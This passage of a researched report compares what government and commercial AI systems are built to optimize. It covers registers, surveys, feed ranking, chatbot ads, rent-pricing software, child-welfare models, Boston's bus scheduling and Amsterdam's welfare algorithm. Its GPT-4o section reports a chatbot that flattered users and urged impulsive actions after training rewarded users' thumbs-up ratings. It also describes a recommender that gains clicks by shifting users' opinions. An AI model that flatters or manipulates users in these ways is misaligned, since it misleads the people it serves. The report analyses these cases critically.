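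About six in ten examples aimed to automate, streamline or personalize services and processes. Nearly half aimed at better decisions or forecasts, and about a third at accountability and spotting anomalies. In the finer categories, the most common aim was making analytical work more productive, at 31 percent, followed by detecting improper transactions or integrity risks, at 25 percent. Tailoring services to people's needs accounted for 15 percent and automating routine tasks for only 9 percent, which the OECD found surprising. Just 4 percent could give citizens, businesses or civic groups new abilities.

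A quarter of these systems look for fraud, error or corruption, which may save public money as well as protect it from abuse. The coding scheme has no separate category for saving money, so a system built mainly to cut spending would probably be coded under productivity or improper transactions.

The OECD says its findings don't generalize to all government AI. Its report also switches between benefits that governments "seek" and benefits that a system has the "potential" to deliver, which are not the same. The report's coders classed a Swedish employment-service tool as tailoring services to personal needs. The tool predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work and guides how the service allocates its resources, so a jobseeker who got less help because of their score might not describe its purpose that way.

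The most common type of activity differs in other collections. It is public services and engagement in a European Union database of nearly 1,500 uses, and enforcement in a Latin American and Caribbean database of about 700 systems. Enforcement there includes support for inspections and image recognition as well as predictive enforcement. Part of the variation may reflect real differences between governments, but the categories don't match the OECD's. Officials also told the OECD that older uses of AI may have become so ordinary that nobody reports them any more. Tax offices have used such systems for a long time, so they could be underrepresented.

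### What companies tell surveys

American companies have no general duty to list their AI systems, so evidence about their aims comes mainly from surveys, and it matters who sponsors them. *The state of AI in 2025*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, drew on an online survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries. Eighty percent said their companies had made efficiency an objective of their AI work. Companies that got the most value from AI were more likely to also aim for growth or innovation.

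McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents described whole companies, not particular systems. The result is poor evidence that firms optimize for whatever earns or saves them money, though it is consistent with that prediction. Nearly any organization would say it wanted to be efficient, and it could say so in a survey without acting on it. A better test would examine what firms do when a cheaper system gives customers or applicants worse results.

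The US Census Bureau, which has no AI services to sell, ran its 2019 Annual Business Survey with the government's statistics center for science and engineering. They asked more than 300,000 firms about AI, robotics and three other technologies, including why the firms had adopted them. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues analyzed the answers in *Automation and the Workforce* (2022). Firms gave various reasons, including automating tasks that workers had been doing. They reported limited or ambiguous effects on the number of people they employed. These answers predate ChatGPT and most of the AI now used in offices.

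The bureau's more frequent Business Trends and Outlook Survey tracks whether businesses use AI or expect to, but not why. A supplement in the winter of 2023–24 also covered what they used it for. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues reported in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) that common uses included marketing automation, virtual agents and the analysis of text and data. Firms often used AI for work that employees had done before, but few said they had cut jobs as a result. Marketing sets these businesses apart from the agencies in the registers, but virtual agents and text analysis are common in government too.

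### Statements of principle, 2016 to 2019

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares what organizations said they valued in 112 documents from 25 countries, written between 2016 and mid-2019. It records which of 25 ethical topics each document covered and in what depth. Governments and nongovernmental organizations covered more topics in their documents than companies did and engaged more with law and regulation. They also consulted more widely when writing them.

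Schiff and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect different beliefs about an organization's responsibilities and a tension between social and economic goals. It may also reflect a difference in scope. A national AI strategy has to deal with schools, courts and jobs, while a company's principles may apply only to its own products, so the company's list would probably be shorter even if its intentions were just as good. These documents show how organizations wanted to present themselves before generative AI became common, but they don't show what a particular system predicts.

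### Why the figures don't line up

New York's register counts tools, while McKinsey's survey counts companies. If ten companies each ran ten AI systems, including one meant to cut costs, a survey of the companies would find that 100 percent use AI for efficiency, but a register of their systems would put the figure at 10 percent. Comparing McKinsey's 80 percent with the OECD's 31 percent for analytical productivity therefore can't show that firms care more about efficiency than governments do.

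GovExec and Brookings report different figures for the same inventory. GovExec reports 56 federal agencies and growth of 105 percent over 2024, while Brookings reports 41 agencies and growth of 69 percent. The percentages differ because GovExec starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses, while Brookings' figures imply a total of about 2,130.

Legal duties also affect which purposes the public sees. A city agency has to report a tool even if some residents may dislike it. OMB tells federal agencies that they may not withhold an entry merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. A company can publicize a system that answers questions faster and keep quiet about one that screens out unprofitable customers. Public registers may therefore make government AI look more intrusive than commercial AI because more of it is disclosed. They can also make government AI look less intrusive than it is,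 since agencies write their own entries and nobody asks them to list unwelcome aims.

"Efficiency" is an ambiguous goal in both sectors. New York's public schools have a chatbot that answers about 1,500 calls a day to their computer help desk and handles about 30 percent of them without a person. Handling those 450 or so calls could shorten waits for other callers or allow a smaller help desk, or some of the callers could simply have given up. Each would count as efficiency in a survey. The ambiguity has become political in Washington. Brookings reports that the Trump administration explicitly linked AI to workforce cuts through DOGE, and suggests that this may make federal staff reluctant to adopt tools that could save them time.

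A system's stated purpose also doesn't specify what it was built to predict, as with the health algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness. New York's register sometimes gives enough detail to reveal such a difference, because agencies have to describe a tool's training data and outputs. The entries for the child-welfare agency's own models specify which recorded event each model predicts and over how many months. But for more than thirty of the tools that involve a vendor, agencies report that the training data, or the process behind it, is proprietary.

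## What do commercial deployments optimize in practice?

In a few cases, the public has learned what a commercial system predicts or rewards because a company explained a mistake, researchers ran an audit or the government sued.

These cases differ in how closely the person affected by the system is connected to the one paying for it. A chatbot subscriber is both. Someone scrolling through a free social media feed is affected by its ranking, but advertisers pay for it. A tenant whose landlord sets rents with software neither uses the software nor pays its vendor. If companies care about quality because they risk losing customers, the subscriber should be the best protected of the three.

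### When the user is the customer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so advertising does not explain this behavior.

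OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

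Suppose a user asks about a plan to quit work and put all their savings into a food truck. The main reward signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal is added with a weight of 0.25, the candid reply wins by 0.925 to 0.825. At a weight of 0.75, the flattering reply wins by 1.275 to 1.175, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

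OpenAI describes something similar. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. It doesn't blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

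The checks before launch missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, among other things, so the test relied partly on the same evidence that had distorted the training.

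OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first announcement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over personality problems, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned early testing by volunteers, but did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

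The episode is weak evidence about the effect of profit. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in replies that people like, but its account doesn't mention revenue, and a charity that trained a chatbot on the same user feedback could make the same mistake. The episode does show that being the customer protects people only partly, because what they approve of in the moment may not be good for them. OpenAI reversed the change quickly once the problem was plain, but flattery is easy to notice when millions of people receive it. Confident, pleasant and slightly wrong answers about pensions might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

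### When advertisers pay for the feed

A social media company that lives on advertising needs people to keep looking at the screen. Its feed ranker usually estimates how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Here *p*₁ might be the probability of a like and *w*₁ the value the company puts on one. In April 2023, Twitter, now called X, used ten such predictions. The weights it published that spring included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an author. The table applies these three weights to two imaginary posts.

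| Predicted reaction | Weight | Friend's vacation photo | Insult aimed at a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Score | | 0.235 | 0.552 |

The insult ranks above the photo because it starts arguments, even though the photo gets four times as many likes. Negative feedback counts heavily against a post, but more than about six readers in a thousand would have to give it before the insult fell below the photo, and most people who dislike a post just scroll past it.

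*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranker gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker had chosen for each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

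The comparison with the newest tweets matters because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. The figures below show the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| What participants reported | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
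| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the platform. For political tweets at least, people's stated preferences differed from what held their attention.

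The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A company that ranked by stated preferences might therefore make its users more comfortable without exposing them to more civil disagreement. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.

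The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet one by one, which people don't normally do when scrolling. The study also captured each feed only once. Twitter let users switch to the chronological feed. Those who kept the ranked feed may have preferred it or may never have changed the setting.

### When it pays to change the user

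Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe a recommender that gained clicks by making its users' opinions more predictable, but it would do this only under certain conditions. Suppose a new user clicks on 10 percent of varied posts and 8 percent of polarizing ones. After twenty polarizing posts, the user's tastes shift, and the user now clicks on 15 percent of polarizing posts.

A system that considers only the next click will show varied posts and get about 10 clicks from a hundred posts. A system that maximizes clicks over the whole hundred will show polarizing posts and get 13.6 clicks, with 1.6 from the first twenty posts and 12 from the other eighty. The two approaches break even at 28 posts, so changing the user produces more clicks only if the user stays for more than 28 posts.

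The gain also depends on whether posts can shift people's tastes and whether the objective counts later clicks. Twitter's formula scored a person's reaction to the post in front of them, so it did not directly reward the ranker for changing anyone's tastes. But companies choose between versions of a ranker by testing which one brings people back. A version that happens to change tastes could do best in a long test even if nobody at the company intended that change.

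The evidence that feeds do this is mixed. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, and the effect may fade. They cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. That experiment couldn't detect a slower effect, in which writers learn what the ranker favors and post more of it, so that even a chronological feed contains more angry posts. Changes in taste also aren't always harmful, since a listener may be glad that a music service taught them to enjoy jazz.

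### When fewer ads earn as much

An advertising business can also lose money by annoying its users. The classic evidence comes from *Focusing on the Long-term*, a 2015 paper by Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang. They tested whether the ads people see on Google's search pages change their clicking habits. In one method, they showed two groups of users different ads for a while, then showed both groups the same ads. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the earlier ads had changed their habits.

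People who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on later ones, which the researchers called ads blindness. Relevant ads that led to good pages had the opposite effect. A short experiment doesn't capture these changes in behavior, so it makes extra ads look more profitable than they are. Suppose a company removes its weakest ads and immediately loses 10 percent of its clicks. If users then start clicking 12 percent more often on the remaining ads, clicks end up at 0.90 × 1.12, or about 101 percent of the original level.

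Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages, and the researchers concluded that such cuts could be neutral or even positive for long-run revenue. The researchers worked for Google and measured clicks on ads, which are only a proxy for whether people found what they were looking for. Still, Google showed fewer ads without a regulator forcing it to, because it measured the effect over a longer period. A manager with a revenue target for the current quarter might have kept the extra ads.

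### Advertising in chatbots

The same question now applies to chatbots. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. By October, the ads were in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief gave that figure in early December, after the Cyber Monday sales. It extrapolates from a holiday peak, and the rate before the holiday period was $2 billion.

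OpenAI appears to have changed how it chooses ads for ChatGPT. In February, it announced that when several advertisers competed, it would first show the ad most relevant to the conversation (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists both relevance and advertisers' bids among the factors. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids per click or bidding aimed at results such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

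Bids can change which ad ranks first. Suppose one advertiser offers $4 a click and has a 1 percent chance of getting one, while another offers $1.50 and has a 2 percent chance. The first ad is worth an average of 4 cents each time it appears and the second 3 cents, although the user is twice as likely to click the second. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, so the weight it gives each factor is unknown.

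According to OpenAI, these ads run on separate systems from the chat model, which can't see an ad unless the user shares it. OpenAI also says that advertisers can't alter or rank the model's responses and receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. If this is accurate, buying an ad gives an advertiser no influence over the answer above it.

The evidence for that separation comes from OpenAI, which reported in March that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. But trust is a poor test of whether answers have changed, because users never see the answer they would have received without ads. People also liked the sycophantic GPT-4o when they first tried it. A better test would ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, from accounts with and without ads, and count how often the answers recommend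 that brand. Neither the February announcement nor the August one includes such a comparison.

Advertising could also affect a chatbot's answers without advertisers changing them directly. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps ads out of its chatbot Claude, argues that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to maximize how much time people spend and how often they return. The most useful conversation may be a short one. Under a flat subscription, an extra message uses computing power and brings in no revenue, whereas with ads it may bring another chance of a click. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a commercial reason to make this argument, but that doesn't change how extra messages affect revenue with subscriptions or ads.

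OpenAI says that it doesn't optimize for time spent and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. To check this, an outsider would need to know which reward signals OpenAI uses to train the model and which metrics it uses to decide on a launch. In its 2025 A/B tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and at "usage patterns", which could mean time spent or something quite different.

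For now, the advertising incentive may be fairly small. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year works out to $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT weekly, while a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Advertising revenue per user varies widely, since many users see no ads and users in some countries are worth far more to advertisers. But OpenAI still has a reason to please free users who might subscribe. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

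Google has placed advertising closer to the answer in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers questions in conversation. *Ads in AI Mode* tells advertisers that the ad formats there are "integrated directly into AI-generated responses" and clearly labeled. Some of the formats Google is building will explain why an advertiser's product is the best answer to the user's question. Google also says that merchants' special offers will appear in the AI Mode response. These formats are designed so that advertisers pay for part of what the user reads, and the label is the user's protection.

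Ad labels work only if people understand them. In late October, Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The same day, Schwartz (2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*) described an apparent trial in which a line above a set of products could read both "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about search engines for a living, couldn't tell from screenshots whether the "All products" results were ads.

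### Software that sets the rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each available apartment. Leasing staff accept or change the recommendation, and the tenant sees only the resulting price.

RealPage sold its pricing software as a way to raise landlords' revenue. Most landlords already want to do that, but competition normally limits what they can charge. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage over the software's use of data. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used it to recommend prices to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

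Suppose a landlord has 100 apartments let at $2,000 a month. Raising the rent to $2,100 would drive away eight tenants and cut income from $200,000 to $193,200, so a landlord acting alone would not do it. But suppose five of the eight would move into empty apartments in a rival's building at $2,000. The two landlords together would then collect $203,200 from the original 100 tenants, so software that took both buildings into account could recommend the increase. The tenants would lose the protection of landlords competing for them.

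Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that those using pricing software raised rents more than others when the market was strong and cut them more when it was weak. This could be harmless, since the software may simply respond faster than a person would. But they also found signs of coordination in their model, and estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a different method and put the average cost at $70 a month. The estimates differ so much because they depend on assumptions about what rents would have been otherwise.

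RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025, with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents. It may still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that had limited price cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Separately, about two dozen property companies, including the apartment manager Greystar, agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

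The settlement changed the software's inputs but not its objective. RealPage can still recommend whatever rent earns a landlord the most, as long as it doesn't use competitors' current private data. Antitrust law protects tenants by keeping landlords in competition, but it doesn't require a landlord's software to account for whether a tenant can afford to stay.

### When profit and users' interests coincide

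A simple calculation connects these cases. Suppose a change to a system would earn a company an extra *g* dollars per user but make the service worse. Let *q* be the share of users who would leave because of it, and *V* the future profit the company loses with each one. The company has a financial reason to leave the system alone only if

*qV* > *g*.

If a change earns a company $2 per user and each user who leaves would have been worth $50, the company should not make the change if more than 4 percent would leave. The same reasoning applies to Google's search ads, though Google could lose revenue even if users stayed but stopped clicking on the ads.

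Several things can make *q* too small to protect anyone. Users may not notice the harm, as when a chatbot's answer leans slightly toward one brand, or they may have nowhere better to go. A tenant notices a rent increase immediately, but moving is expensive and the building across the street may use the same software. Similarly, patients often can't easily switch from a private insurer that uses software to review claims, because their employer chose it. And *q* leaves out anyone who was never a customer, such as the target of an insulting post.

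Even a large *q* helps only if people leave for the right reasons. Users who enjoy flattery may abandon the more candid chatbot, in which case competition pushes companies toward the worse product. The company also has to measure for long enough to see people leave, because a two-week test will record most of *g* and very little of *qV*.

None of these cases clearly contradicts the prediction that firms optimize for whatever earns or saves them money. Google gave up short-term revenue for a long-run return. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update protected its reputation as well as its users. Anthropic's refusal to sell ads is the closest to a counterexample, because it turns down money that its rival collects. But Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business customers, and a promise of no ads may help it win them. The prediction would face a stronger test if advertising grew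 large enough that keeping the promise clearly cost Anthropic more than it brought in.

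## What do city deployments optimize in practice?

Outsiders rarely examine a public system in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how few independent evaluations of such systems exist. The well-documented cases are not a random sample, because journalists look for systems that may be hurting people and researchers tend to publish studies of systems that worked. The cases below, from New York, Boston and Amsterdam, therefore can't show how often cities get things wrong. But each is documented well enough to compare what the city announced with what its system counted.

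### Which abuse investigations get a second look

Analysts at New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, built the model that selects about 3,000 of the agency's 50,000 yearly investigations for extra review. The agency has used it since May 2018. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates each child's risk of severe harm over the next two years, and the highest child's score becomes the score for the case.

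The model's stated purpose is to find the children in greatest danger. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, its target variable is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. An allegation is substantiated when investigators find enough evidence to support it. Abuse therefore counts in the training data only if somebody reports it and the agency confirms it; otherwise, the model is trained as though the child was safe.

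Suppose 20 of every 1,000 children suffer abuse in each of two neighborhoods. In one, teachers and doctors report most cases, and investigators confirm 15 of the 20. In the other, they confirm five. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rate the risk of harm three times as high in the first neighborhood. Reviewers will then spend more time there, and what they find will go into the next round of training data.

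In New York, people report Black families to the agency at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The Markup also obtained the agency's internal audit of an earlier version of the model, which was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. That version used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and the length of calls about the child. It left out race, but the agency acknowledged in the audit that geography could partly stand in for it. The agency has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, and the city's register now describes the inputs as records of families' past and current contact with the child-welfare system.

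The audit also found that the model predicted severe harm better than the agency's old selection criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old, but that its predictions about hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". A high error rate among selected cases is normal when the outcome is rare. If severe harm followed 1 percent of 50,000 investigations, there would be 500 such cases. A model that selected 3,000 cases, including 300 of those 500, would be wrong in 90 percent of its selections, but a random selection of 3,000 would include only about 30 of them.

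The other 2,700 families may have reason to mind, depending on what a review involves. According to the register, reviewers look for gaps in routine paperwork and practice, then ask the field office to fix them. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. The Markup describes a more intrusive review, in which a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview relatives or consult the agency's family court lawyers. Both accounts could be accurate, since checking an investigator's work can easily lead to more questions for the family.

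The agency told The Markup that it had not studied whether the extra review changes the outcome of a case, and that designing an experiment to test this wasn't feasible. A simpler study might be able to compare the last few hundred cases to make the list with the first few hundred to miss it, since the two groups should be very similar. Severe harm is probably too rare to show a difference between them, but extra interviews or referrals to services might be common enough.

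The model's accuracy can't show whether reviews protect children, because a prediction looks wrong afterward if the review prevents abuse and right if the review uncovers it. The system finds children whose later abuse the agency is likely to record, but nobody has shown that reviewing their cases makes them safer.

### A hundred housing vouchers

The same agency has 100 housing vouchers for families receiving its prevention services, which support families while their children live at home. Since April 2023, a model has helped the agency decide which families to consider first. The model predicts whether a family will apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months.

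Families apply for shelter themselves, so this target depends less on an investigator's judgment than substantiated abuse does. But a family sleeping in a cousin's living room may never apply, and so would count as housed. The model's inputs also come entirely from child-welfare records, such as past investigations and time in foster care, which contain little direct information about rent or evictions.

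The consequences of an error differ too. A family ranked too high gets a conversation about housing, and the service provider then judges its needs in person. A family ranked too low may miss a voucher, though the agency has other ways to find candidates. As with the patients Sheth and colleagues studied, the families at greatest risk aren't necessarily the ones a voucher would help most.

A third model predicts whether children in prevention services will be the subject of another investigation that confirms maltreatment. The agency uses it to evaluate the organizations that provide those services, sorting their programs into four groups by the average risk of the families served. This helps correct a misleading performance metric, because an organization that took the hardest cases would otherwise look worse than one that avoided them. All three models were in use in 2025, and none involved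 a vendor.

### Boston's buses and school bells

Boston Public Schools wanted to spend less on busing students. In 2017 it spent around $2,000 per student on transport, the highest figure in the country, and transport took up about a tenth of its budget, according to AITPM's *Worth a Read* (2019), a newsletter for transport planners. Costs kept rising even as fewer students rode the buses. The district held a public competition to find a better way to plan routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

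The team's algorithm assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes, and assigns buses to the routes. In the summer of 2017 it helped the district cut its fleet by 7 percent, saving about $5 million, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

The competition also asked for help with school start times, where the trade-offs were much harder. Many districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, argue that districts tend to improvise these schedules, and that the results can be expensive, unfair and bad for students' health, mainly because early starts deprive teenagers of sleep. Their method lets a district compare schedules that balance its goals differently.

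Suppose a high school has 1,000 students and two elementary schools have 400 each. Each school needs ten buses, and each bus costs $100,000 a year no matter how many trips it makes.

| Schedule | Buses | Yearly cost | Teenagers starting at 7:30 | Young children starting at 7:30 | Young children starting at 9:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All schools at 8:30 | 30 | $3 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High school first | 10 | $1 million | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
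| An elementary school first | 10 | $1 million | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Cost rules out the first schedule but doesn't settle the choice between the other two. Putting an elementary school first lets 1,000 teenagers sleep later, but 400 small children have to start at 7:30. The district could instead start all the schools at 8:30, but this would cost an extra $2 million a year, or $2,500 for each of the 800 young children who would otherwise start very early or late. The algorithm can calculate that cost, but someone else has to decide whether the later start is worth the money.

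Fairness matters in choosing which of the two elementary schools starts first. They are the same size, so the order doesn't affect bus costs or the total amount of sleep. Unless the district asks for the inconvenient times to be shared, the same neighborhoods could get them every year.

In December 2017 Boston's School Committee approved a policy of later starts for older students and earlier finishes for younger ones. The district then published a new schedule under which many young children would have started and finished school much earlier. Parents protested, partly because they would have needed child care in the early afternoon, and the district withdrew the schedule within weeks. K-12 Dive reports that the district shelved the start-time changes but kept working with the MIT team on transport.

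Bertsimas later said that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children. He has a point, since the families who would have lost out knew who they were, and parents who come to school meetings aren't a random sample. But the parents were also pointing to a real cost, because the district's savings on buses don't help someone who has to pay for three more hours of child care every afternoon.

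The protest changed what the deployment was optimized for, though it doesn't show that the old schedule was better overall. The full plan accounted for cost, sleep and fairness, but the part that remained saved money on routes and left the school day unchanged. Few families have reason to object to a more efficient bus route, but a new start time can disrupt a household's whole day.

Most accounts of the results come from people close to the project. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, a company Bertsimas started has built the approach into software for other districts, and was working with three of them and talking to almost 30. The route savings are plausible, since a district can count its buses, but the benefits of the start-time plan had not been tested.

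### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to catch more incorrect applications while investigating fewer people. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry also mentions keeping welfare affordable. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal documents projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

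The model learned to predict "investigation worthiness" from about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. City employees made the final decision.

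In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
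| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalize the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

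That choice matters because equalizing one measure leaves the other unequal, unless the model makes no false accusations at all. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group that needed no investigation, which is 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch ones. If the city got the second measure to exactly 14 percent for both groups, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would face a 14 / 53 = 26 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 14 / 40 = 35 percent for a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong.

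Part of the difference between 53 and 40 percent may reflect prejudice, since city staff decided which applications deserved investigation and the city admitted that their labels were subjective. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. It found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. Afterward, the two groups were nearly equal on the city's chosen measure. But the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch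 applicants on the last measure grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

Smart Check then ran on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. With so few applications, some of this reversal could be chance.

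The extra investigations are easier to explain. More than half the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. The model had therefore learned from an unusually suspicious group. A rough correction shows how much this can matter:

- A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1.
- In training the two kinds of case were about equally common, so the starting odds were 1 to 1. At a rate of 7 percent they are 7 / 93, or about 0.075 to 1.
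- Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of 9 percent.

Under the threshold rule, acting at 56 percent makes sense if a needless investigation does slightly more harm than a justified one does good, but acting at 9 percent makes sense only if a justified investigation does about ten times as much good as a needless one does harm. The true figure may not be 9 percent, because the caseworkers' 7 percent isn't the true rate of faulty applications. Still, the city may have adopted a much harsher policy than it intended. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, and says raising it would have been easy.

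The city's own conclusion was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but couldn't establish whether the model discriminated. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no current human decisions to compare it with.

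The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, had opposed the system from the start. In March 2022 it told the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but went ahead with the pilot.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check project, and the city council backed the decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

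The decision is some evidence that public agencies don't always take available savings. But the €2.4 million was a projection, and the pilot gave little reason to believe it. Stopping would have tested the city's principles more if the system had clearly been saving money.

### A chatbot for business owners

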